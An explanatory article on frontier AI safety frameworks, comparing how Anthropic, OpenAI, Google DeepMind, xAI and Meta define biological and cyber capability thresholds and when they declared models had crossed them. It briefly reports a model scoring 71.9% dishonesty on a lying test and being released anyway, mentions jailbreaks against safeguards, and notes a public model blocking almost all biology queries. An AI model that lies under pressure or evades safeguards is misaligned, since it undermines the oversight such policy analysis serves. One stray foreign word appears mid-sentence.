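# Why some AI developers declare dangerous-capability thresholds and others do not, and what this does to their incentives

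## What it means to declare a capability threshold

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable in existence, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a policy that names the model abilities the company considers dangerous and sets out what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

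Most frameworks depend on a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, counting xAI's, although xAI relies heavily on benchmark scores where most others describe an ability in words. A threshold declaration is a developer's public statement that a model has reached, or may have reached, one of its own thresholds. Several developers have made such declarations since May 2025, including Meta in April 2026. Others have released models with similar test scores without making a declaration.

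### The if-then rule

The core of a safety framework is a promise that the developer will have particular safeguards in place if a model has a particular ability. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or theft of a model. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering requests and answers, and protecting the weights, which are the numerical parameters that make up the model.

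GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by a policy research institute, describes how Anthropic's first policy matched each level of capability with its own set of required safeguards, an "AI Safety Level" or ASL. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. Since October 2024, "ASL" has referred only to the safeguards, so strictly speaking "ASL-3" describes the safeguards Anthropic applies once a model reaches a threshold, not the model itself.

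OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers of capability, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It promises to release such a model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with Critical capability creates an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards during its development as well. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

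Anthropic has loosened the "then" half of the rule. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the recommendations. The practical gap for biological weapons is small so far, because Anthropic also promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects to keep meeting its own recommendation.

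### Four wordings of the biological threshold

Help with biological weapons is one of the threats that frameworks most often cover, so it is the best basis for comparing them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* rates each model as "critical", "high", or "moderate or lower". These documents repeatedly use the abbreviation CBRN, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

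| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help leads to | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: non-novel chemical/biological weapons production (formerly CBRN-3, tied to ASL-3 safeguards) | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and also deploying, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Not stated |
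| OpenAI: High biological and chemical capability | "Novice" actors: anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating "known biological or chemical threats" | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 |
| Google: CBRN uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" in reference scenarios | A world without generative AI |
| Meta: high risk | Small cells of low or moderate skill, or well-resourced groups of high skill, depending on the scenario | A substantial contribution to a scenario that could end in catastrophe | Existing tools without general-purpose AI |

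All four thresholds centre on much the same thing, a model that lets people without expert training make a known chemical or biological weapon capable of mass harm, when older tools would not have been enough. A model that clearly did this and also helped them use the weapon would cross every threshold in the table.

The definitions differ more in borderline cases. Suppose a model helps a novice produce a pathogen but not spread it. OpenAI would rate the model High because its definition requires only help with creation, whereas Anthropic's also requires help with deployment. Meta would rate a model high risk if it did little for novices but helped a well-funded team of specialists scale up production of a known agent, because Meta lists that scenario. The same model would fit neither of OpenAI's tiers, since High concerns novices and Critical concerns either novel threats or a production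 cycle that runs without human intervention. Google classifies attackers by resources instead of skill. In April 2026 it also added a lower "tracked" level for help that creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm, so a model that enables only smaller attacks would reach that level but no higher.

Anthropic's threshold has also narrowed over time. The older CBRN-3 wording, which METR reproduces, included radiological and nuclear weapons and set no minimum for the damage. The current wording drops those weapons and adds the condition about catastrophic damages, so Anthropic declarations from 2025 and late 2026 refer to slightly different thresholds.

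None of the four developers quantifies the key term in its threshold. Anthropic writes "significantly", OpenAI "meaningful", Meta "substantially", and Google "severe scale". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on AI Lab Watch, which monitors AI companies, argues that the wording of OpenAI's High biological threshold leaves it unclear which capability is at issue. Two careful teams could read a threshold correctly, look at the same evidence, and still disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

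Uplift is the help a model gives a person beyond what they could do with other tools, so its size depends on which tools one counts. The three baselines stated in the last column of the table all leave out the chatbots that rivals sell today. The thresholds therefore track absolute risk, the risk a model poses whatever other models exist, rather than marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other developers' models already pose. Under these wordings, the fact that rivals' models have the same capability is no reason to call a threshold unmet. Rivals matter later, when a developer decides how strong its safeguards need to be. OpenAI and Google both have competitor clauses, which let a developer's duties depend on what its competitors do.

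### Five statements about a threshold

A developer can say that a model meets a threshold, that it does not, or that it does but safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. The developer can also say that it cannot rule out that the model meets the threshold, or that the model has set off an early warning. Readers often confuse these claims.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This was a precautionary declaration: OpenAI had not shown that the model was below the threshold, which is a much weaker claim than showing that it was above. By 1 September, OpenAI had run more evaluations and stated in *Path to Astra* that the model meets the threshold.

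The idea goes back to October 2024, when Anthropic adopted a rule requiring "an affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from its thresholds. Under such a rule, an unclear result counts against the model because the developer cannot make the case.

Early warnings are weaker still. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly before its critical capability levels, to catch models that might reach a level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses one, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response. If Google judges that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the response may be to move the alert threshold. OpenAI's "indicative thresholds", by contrast, are scores on automated tests, chosen in advance to signal that a model may already have reached the capability threshold.

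The remaining confusion is between risk before and after safeguards. The thresholds in the table describe what a model could enable with its safeguards removed, so judging a model against them produces a pre-mitigation finding. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Meta first rates the model without safeguards, and will release a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce its risk to "moderate or lower". For biology, Meta's example of an acceptable result is at least 80% refusals or safe answers on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% when testers use a typical set of attacks to get around the safeguards. A single Meta report can therefore correctly rate the same model high risk before safeguards and moderate risk after them.

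A developer makes a threshold declaration when it states that a model meets a capability threshold or that it cannot rule this out. A published finding that the model meets the threshold before mitigations also counts, however low the residual risk. A residual-risk rating published alone does not count, because it leaves open what the model could do without mitigations. An alert counts only if the developer adds that the model may already be at the threshold, and a test score above an indicative level counts only if the developer states the conclusion in words. Releasing a model without any declaration is a non-declaration, whatever the reason. This includes developers that tested carefully and explained why the threshold is unmet, as well as developers that said nothing.

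### Testing, safeguarding and declaring

Developers that declare a threshold have usually also tested the model, added safeguards and explained why, but each of these four actions can happen without the others.

Developers routinely test models without declaring that they have crossed a threshold. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model its framework covers, and takes the process no further if the result is below the line. Developers can also add safeguards without a declaration. OpenAI starts work on them when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding, and Meta says it may add precautionary measures to models it rates moderate or lower. An outsider who notices strict refusals on virology questions therefore cannot tell from them whether the developer reached a conclusion about the threshold, or what that conclusion was.

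A declaration can come before the safeguards are complete. When OpenAI made its August statement about Astra, it was still tightening security and had paused internal uses of the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI said it made the statement to be transparent with the public and the safety and security communities.

The frameworks also differ in how much they oblige a developer to say publicly:

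- Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, which will discuss whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. It also undertakes to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its marginal contribution is small.
- OpenAI promises to publish its capability results and its reasoning for major releases, and to describe the safeguards if a model is beyond High.
- Meta promises a report with each frontier release, giving the risk rating and the grounds for it.
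- Google promises less. It "aims" to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and it may consider telling other outside organisations. A public declaration by Google goes further than its framework asks.

Safeguards cost money to build and can annoy legitimate users, while a declaration may damage the developer's reputation or invite scrutiny. A developer that wants to avoid only these effects of a declaration can add the safeguards without saying why.

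### The wordings applied to one model

A new model might score 40% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories on which expert virologists average about 22%. It might also beat experts on other written biology tests, but nobody has studied whether novices can carry out laboratory work with its help. The model would clearly contain a lot of biological knowledge, but nobody would know whether that knowledge could get a beginner through weeks of failed cultures and contaminated samples.

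At OpenAI, the scores would go to an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group. The framework gives it three main options. It can find that the model crossed the threshold, find that it did not, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include a laboratory study. OpenAI describes the "not crossed" finding as being for models that scored below the indicative levels on automated tests. If OpenAI had set that level at expert performance, the imagined model would have exceeded it, and the committee would have to declare the threshold crossed or ask for more research, unless it found grounds to discount the test. The committee can declare a threshold crossed without a laboratory study. "Cannot rule out" is not one of the three options, though OpenAI's handling of Astra shows that it thinks it can use the phrase.

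Anthropic's answer depends on which version of its policy applies. The 2024 rule required an affirmative case that the model was well short of the threshold. That case is very hard to make when the model has expert-level scores and there is no novice study to weigh against them, so the result would likely have been "cannot rule out". The 2026 policy drops this rule. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, and asks for reasoned argument instead. It could defend "met", "cannot rule out" or "not met", as long as it published its reasons.

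The text allows Google to say only that the model reached the alert threshold, or to judge, on expert advice, that it reached the critical level. Only the second statement is a declaration. Google could stop at the first because the critical level requires uplift that produces additional expected harm at severe scale, and a written test does not measure harm.

Before settling on a rating, Meta would have to follow high scores on its first round of tests with closer assessment, such as uplift studies or sessions in which experts probe the model. In cybersecurity, a model that passes the simple tests counts provisionally as high risk until the harder ones are done. Meta has no such rule for biology. But it treats comparison with domain experts as one way to judge whether a model removes an attacker's bottleneck, so it too could rate a model "high" without a laboratory study.

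So the same scores could lead one company to declare and another not to, without either breaking its own rules. None of the four frameworks requires the developer to commission the missing study, and much depends on who bears the burden of proof without it. Skipping the study pushes the developer toward declaring if it must show that the model is safely below the line, but still allows it not to declare if a declaration requires evidence of real-world harm.

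## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their declarations

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each made their first threshold declaration between May and August 2025. All three declarations were precautionary and covered biological weapons. None of the developers had a study of novices doing laboratory work with its model, so each had to decide what to do without one.

### Claude Opus 4

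In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, without them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to give its next most advanced model stronger protections even if nobody had yet established that it needed them. Sonnet 3.7 was well below the threshold, but it had improved on tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic wanted the protections working before its policy required them, and it expected to have to correct mistakes in the first version.

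Before release, Anthropic tested its new models, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, and published the results in a system card. Most of the tests were "rule-out" evaluations, in which a low score shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability. "Rule-in" evaluations, which show that a model has the ability, are harder to run because they usually involve people attempting a task with the model's help. Anthropic tried to rule out the ASL-3 threshold for Sonnet 4 and concentrated on ruling out the next threshold up, ASL-4, for Opus 4.

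The clearest comparison between the models comes from a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans. The average score was 25% without Claude, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4, which is about 2.5 times the score without Claude.

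| Evaluation | Anthropic's limits | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in the planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant extra risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× | 1.53× |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% | Slightly below Sonnet 4 |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% | Slightly below Sonnet 4 |
| Bioweapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 | 18 |
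| VCT | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above | Above |

The uplift from Opus 4 was within Anthropic's limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule the threshold out. That was reasonable with groups this small. The average for Opus 4 had a margin of 13 percentage points either way, and seven more points would have raised the uplift to 2.8. On the other hand, every participant made at least one critical error, and Anthropic regards a written plan as a much weaker test than real laboratory work.

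In the long virology tasks, the model works through the steps of acquiring a pathogen, including the design of genetic sequences and laboratory protocols. Opus 4 passed the 80% line on one of the two tasks. Sonnet 4 scored between 50% and 80% on both, a range in which Anthropic's own scheme calls for further evaluation. These scores favoured treating the two models differently but did not require it, and Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 on other evidence. Part of that evidence was Sonnet 4's lower uplift in the planning trial, though the trial used an early version that was probably weaker than the one Anthropic released. The rest came from three days of questioning by Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the process and that Sonnet 4's improvements were too small to increase harm.

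Written tests showed little difference between the models. All three beat the experts' average on the VCT, and Sonnet 4 scored lower on it than Sonnet 3.7. Such tests also lose their value quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, found that models soon approach perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology, though not yet on the VCT.

Anthropic said it "could not conclusively rule out" that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. In its launch announcement, it added that it would keep evaluating the model and might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

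The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop "universal jailbreaks", prompting strategies that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, because someone making a weapon would need a long series of answers. The company also paid outside researchers to find such jailbreaks and set up exemptions for vetted organisations. It applied more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave its systems, so a thief would struggle to copy a file as large as the weights before anyone noticed.

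### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as High in biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but was taking a precautionary approach. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive mitigations.

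OpenAI considered its earlier models already "on the cusp" of High, and ChatGPT agent was somewhat better. OpenAI believed that improvements that each looked minor could together carry a model across the threshold. This is a good argument for declaring at some point, but it is less clear why OpenAI did so with ChatGPT agent, since the argument would have applied almost as well to the model before it.

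The test results do not show a sharp break either:

- On virology troubleshooting questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models. All of them, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%.
- On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it had the best score of any OpenAI model tested, but remained below the median expert's 42%.
- On questions about tacit knowledge, the kind that people usually gain only by doing the work, all the tested models beat the 63% that marks the 80th percentile of PhD experts. None reached the experts' consensus score of 80%.

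SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, found that it outperformed OpenAI's earlier o3 model on tasks that require finding and combining many sources. ChatGPT agent correctly answered four of ten hard questions of this sort, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio considered some of these abilities qualitatively new and particularly useful to a malicious actor.

OpenAI also had seven outside experts spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. The experts saw substantial potential uplift, mainly for graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set back a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. The card lists seven kinds of biological evaluation, and novices did not attempt the work in any of them. The threshold is about novices, so OpenAI had to判断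 their uplift from expert opinion and indirect test scores.

OpenAI's safeguards resembled Anthropic's. OpenAI trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to withhold detailed, actionable help on research that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the answer. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught about 84% of the content it should have stopped. OpenAI can ban users and, in extreme cases, may notify the police.

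OpenAI also guarded against a scenario outside its High threshold, in which the model helps experts create and use known biological agents. It mentioned additional security controls against theft of the model's weights but, as the commentary *ChatGPT Agent* points out, did not say whether it had met its own security standard for High models.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025. The model explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, and Google ran a full set of danger evaluations because the model's abilities differed so much from those of earlier Gemini 2.5 models. The relevant critical capability level, CBRN uplift level 1, was then worded to cover a model that could significantly assist a "low-resourced actor" and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event.

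Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) states without qualification that the model had reached the alert threshold for this level. For the critical capability level (CCL) itself, the results table lists "More evaluation needed to determine if CCL reached". Eleven pages later, in the section on mitigations, Google writes that it "cannot rule out" that the model has reached the CCL, but Google never stated that the model had reached it.

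Press coverage blurred these distinctions. The Decoder, a technology news site, overstated Google's claim when it reported that the model had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas", and understated it in the same article by reporting that the model "may have" reached the alert threshold.

Google based its judgment mainly on the model's general capabilities and on the views of fifteen experts, eight from inside the company and seven from outside. The experts worked through attack scenarios with the model, then estimated how much it would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Google did not give these estimates, but summarised them as "substantial uplift in some parts of the harm journey" compared with web searches. The model also outscored Google's earlier models on every multiple-choice biology and chemistry test in the card. Interim results from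 outside testers were more mixed. The testers found occasional errors that only an expert would notice, which limits the model's value to a beginner.

Google trained the model not to give dangerous answers and added filters and rate limits. It also set up monitoring, with software to flag possible misuse and reviewers, including weapons specialists, to check what was flagged. The security of the model's weights already met the level Google's framework required. Before launch, an internal council reviewed a safety case, a structured argument that the mitigations dealt with the risks Google had identified.

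### Whether Google's declaration was weaker

Google appears to have declared less than Anthropic and OpenAI. Those two companies referred to the thresholds that require stronger safeguards, while Google's headline finding concerned an early warning. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, in force at the time, supports this reading because it describes the alert only as an early warning.

But the sentence in the mitigations section goes further than the alert. "Cannot rule out" is the same claim that Anthropic made about Opus 4, applied to a similar threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) later confirmed this meaning, stating that the company initially "could not rule out" that Deep Think had reached the critical level. Google's statement about Deep Think was therefore a full precautionary declaration. Google presented it less prominently,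 leaving the phrase out of both the results table and the card's closing summary.

OpenAI made the firmest decision, because it assigned the launch to the High category while Anthropic and Google described their assessments as unfinished. But OpenAI's phrase "no definitive evidence" is no stronger a claim about what the model could do than "cannot rule out". Anthropic supported its claim best, because it published an uplift trial with numbers and the limits it judged them against. Anthropic kept some thresholds and results private to avoid helping attackers, as Google did with its threat scenarios.

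### Which later models kept the status

Google withdrew its declaration within four months. The November report states that "subsequent analysis confirmed" that Deep Think had not reached the critical level. Google had changed the level to its current wording in September 2025, and the statement does not specify which wording the analysis used.

Under the new wording, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold for CBRN. It showed no statistically significant change on the VCT, and it did better than Deep Think on a test of molecular cloning. Google therefore gave a lower rating to a model with at least comparable scores on these tests. Google says the older method focused on capability in isolation, while the new one estimates real-world harm. Its evidence about real-world harm included expert testers' findings that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time and lacked the detail that attackers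 with low or medium resources would need. Google also considered preliminary results from a randomised trial in which novices did physical laboratory work with AI help, although the trial used earlier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the lower rating came from this evidence and how much from the new definition.

Google kept its CBRN mitigations in place for Gemini 3 Pro anyway. It also turned the phrase from the Deep Think card into a formal category. When Google lacks the evidence to rule out that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), it now designates the model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies mitigations. Google includes a safety margin in this judgment to account for the limits of its tests.

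In August 2025 OpenAI treated its next major model, gpt-5-thinking (the reasoning version of GPT-5), as High in biology, "similarly to ChatGPT agent", and repeated the sentence about definitive evidence almost word for word.

Anthropic kept ASL-3 protections for its later flagship models and had to decide whether they needed more. In his post *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the decision to leave that model at ASL-3 as "non-trivial", because Anthropic was already preparing for ASL-4. Keeping the status makes sense because a developer that could not rule out a threshold for one model will rarely be able to rule it out for a more capable successor, unless it gets better evidence or, like Google, also changes the definition.

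### Anthropic's two biological thresholds in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic called its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1, and its higher threshold for novel ones CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for the April 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, records CB-1 as "likely crossed", though this may be the note-taker's wording rather than Anthropic's. In June Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and in July it used the same verb for Claude Opus 5.

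In September 2026, Anthropic used stronger wording, writing that it judged Claude Mythos 5.1 to have CB-1 capabilities. Taken literally, this is a finding that the model meets the threshold, rather than a precaution as before. The change of verb may not mean much, however, since Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, goes back to treating the model as reaching the lower threshold.

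The harder decisions now concern the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

That admission fits with a finding of "not crossed" partly because Anthropic had recently narrowed the threshold. The earlier wording covered models that significantly help threat actors with novel weapons. Under the new wording, the model must "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that the new wording is strictly harder to meet and so weakens the policy. He also objects that Anthropic called the change a clarification in a system card but a revision in the policy itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists it as an updated threshold.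 Mythos 5 might well have met the older wording, if the uplift Anthropic described extends to novel weapons.

Anthropic added safeguards without a CB-2 finding. It sells each of these models in two forms, Fable for general users and Mythos for vetted organisations. When it launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries because it was concerned about skilled attackers who can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. It again judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell below CB-2, and kept biological safeguards on the public version.

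The same arrangement continued in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable and an application process for access to Mythos. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

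### Cyber capability

Google was early to report a warning about cyberattacks, when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift level 1. Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro later reached it too. Each time, Google found that the model had not reached the critical level. It added mitigations and tested more often, but its reports were alerts, not threshold declarations. The view that Google's wording is weaker is therefore correct for cyber but wrong for Deep Think and biology.

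Google's cyber tests also show how hard it is to keep an alert informative. Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's key skills benchmark, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, nearly exhausting the test. Google had by then built a harder version, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of its 13 challenges from start to finish, which gave Google grounds to place the model below the critical level. ConductAtlas's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' published terms, records that the next model also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level.

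OpenAI went further, and by September 2026 it had placed Astra at Critical for cyber. In July 2025 it had rated ChatGPT agent two tiers lower, below High, after the model performed about as well as o3 and failed to complete a simulated network attack even with hints. OpenAI did not declare either ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 Critical for biology. One likely reason is that a developer can test a cyberattack on a simulated network in days, while a study of what novices can do in a laboratory takes months and needs human volunteers.

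## What xAI, Meta and Chinese developers published instead

A developer may release a model without a threshold declaration because it has no capability threshold to compare its test results with, or because it judged the model to be below the threshold. It may also have published no tests of dangerous abilities, in which case outsiders usually cannot tell whether it ran any. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had no capability threshold in 2025 and reported in 2026 that its models were below one. Meta said little about its open-weight models in 2025 and made a declaration a year later. Chinese developers mostly published tests of whether their models refuse harmful requests, if they published safety tests at all.

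### Grok 4 and the "low risk" conclusion

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that other leading developers treat such a report as standard. The report xAI eventually published is dated 20 August.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) named biology as the area of highest concern and reported that Grok 4's abilities there, tested without safeguards, "significantly exceed human expert baselines". Anthropic and OpenAI had recently responded to similar evidence by saying that they could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, or that they lacked definitive evidence about it. xAI concluded that, with its mitigations, Grok 4 "overall presents a low risk for malicious use and loss of control".

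The two statements are compatible because one concerns capability before safeguards and the other concerns residual risk. xAI also pointed out, fairly, that a high score on a knowledge test shows greater capability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk". But xAI never said whether Grok 4 without safeguards could help a novice make a weapon, which is the judgment needed to connect the two statements.

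xAI came close to declaring a threshold when it explained why it puts biological weapons ahead of other risks. It wrote that frontier models "significantly lower the barrier to entry to the creation of bioweapons". A developer that said this of its own model would be close to declaring OpenAI's High threshold. xAI said it of frontier models in general, although it described Grok 4 as one of the models pushing that frontier. By April 2026 it had softened the claim to say that such models "may" lower the barrier.

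xAI added safeguards much like those of the developers that had made declarations. It trained Grok 4 to refuse, put its refusal policy into the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), and placed filters for biological and chemical weapons on all its products. The filters look for the steps that xAI considers critical to making a weapon, such as acquiring listed pathogens, getting around controls on restricted supplies, or growing viruses in animal cells. xAI did not test radiological or nuclear abilities. It argued that governments restrict both the information and the materials.

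*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts xAI with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that say their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities. This reasonably describes what xAI believed about Grok 4. The post also complains that xAI did not explain what its filters were or how well they worked. xAI did describe them briefly, but gave no figures for how much they caught.

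Even on this generous reading, xAI did not make a threshold declaration, because it never stated that Grok 4 had reached a level defined in its safety framework. The framework had no such level for biology.

### What xAI's numerical limits measured

Until June 2026, xAI's frameworks used numbers where other developers used words like "meaningful" and "substantially". Most of these numbers did not measure capability, although they made the frameworks look unusually precise.

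| Version | Numerical limits | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Examples only, including 15% on the VCT and 50% lying on a test of honesty | Unclear, but probably the model with safeguards on |
| August 2025 | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries; dishonesty in fewer than 1 in 2 cases | Behaviour of the model as deployed |
| December 2025 | The same two | The same |
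| June 2026 | None published | Not applicable |

The draft is the hardest to interpret because xAI never specified whether safeguards should be on or off during testing. xAI listed possible limits for six tests of dangerous knowledge or skill, and wrote that it would consider its safeguards adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within them. This suggests testing with safeguards on, since a model that refused to answer would score badly. The sample limits also suggest this. The best model of January 2025 already scored 35.4% on the VCT, so a 15% limit on raw ability would have ruled out models already on sale. However, xAI described the tests as measures of both capability and resistance to misuse.

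The draft could not have affected Grok 4. xAI intended it only for models "not currently in development", and it later disclosed that it had begun training Grok 4 around September 2024. xAI also promised an updated version of the draft within three months but did not publish one until August, about six months after the draft.

In that version, xAI (2025) kept the VCT and several other tests but removed the limits attached to them. The two limits it adopted apply to the model's behavior in use. For the biological and chemical limit, xAI worked with SecureBio to write a set of harmless and restricted queries, and required the system to answer fewer than one in twenty of the restricted ones. The honesty limit uses MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral prompts with its answers under pressure to lie.

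Neither limit measures capability, so a future Grok could know ten times as much about pathogens and still pass, as long as it refused the restricted queries. xAI's framework applies heightened safeguards when a user makes a dangerous request, not when a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. Its thresholds are therefore not capability thresholds, though METR counted xAI among the developers whose frameworks contain thresholds.

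There is a case for a threshold based on refusal rates, because most people will only ever encounter the protected model, and refusals are easier to measure than the uplift a novice would get in a laboratory. But such a threshold does not measure what an attacker gains by stealing the weights or finding a reliable jailbreak, and those dangers grow with capability. Outsiders also have difficulty checking the result. The Grok 4 card reports almost no answers to a broad set of criminal requests, but gives no separate figure for the queries written with SecureBio.

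The honesty limit was lenient, and xAI soon exceeded it. Grok 4 passed with a dishonesty rate of 43%. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%, a week after publishing the framework. xAI argued that the model was weaker than Grok 4 in dangerous domains and that few people would use a coding model as a general assistant. It did not directly acknowledge that it had broken its own rule. xAI had left room for exceptions by writing in the framework that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risk shown by a particular benchmark. An exception that broad made even the published numbers closer to targets than to conditions of release.

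xAI released two more models under the August framework. Its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) repeats the low-risk conclusion, and its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) adds measurements of the input filters, which addresses part of the earlier complaint.

In December, xAI (2025) renamed the policy its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* and said that it complied with California's new transparency law. xAI replaced its own figure of more than 100 deaths with the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The two numerical limits stayed the same.

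Both are gone from the framework that xAI (2026) published on 30 June 2026. It refers to "risk tiers" and to deciding "whether a threshold has been reached", but does not define a tier or state a threshold. It also omits the list of named benchmarks and the detailed list of critical steps towards a weapon.

The new version describes xAI's decision process more fully than the 2025 version did. xAI commits to estimating the probability and severity of each risk, adding a safety margin, and releasing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It lists human uplift studies among the methods it may use. However, the new version no longer specifies what result would change xAI's decision.

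### Below a threshold that xAI has not published

xAI began to use the language of thresholds in its model reports at about the time the numbers disappeared. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, it wrote that it was releasing the model with safeguards "appropriate for its capability threshold". It did not name the threshold, and the December framework, then in force, did not contain one for capability.

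In that card, xAI concluded only that Grok 4.20, with safeguards, does not pose significantly more risk than earlier generations. Readers learn little from this comparison unless the risk from the earlier models was acceptable, and for biology, xAI's case for that rested on the unexplained step in the Grok 4 card. The supporting text also mistakenly describes Grok 4.20 as doing worse than humans on a test of genetic cloning, when xAI's own table shows the model scoring 67% and humans 60%.

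The next report, the *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, was more definite. xAI, by then trading as SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). SpaceXAI dated the first version of the card six days later. In the card, the company describes the model's biological and chemical knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold" and infers "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor".

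A trained virologist is an odd choice, because the lower biological thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI concern people with only basic technical training. A virologist may gain little from a model that would help an undergraduate a great deal. Even if xAI's inference is correct, it therefore doesn't establish how much a model would help people with only basic training.

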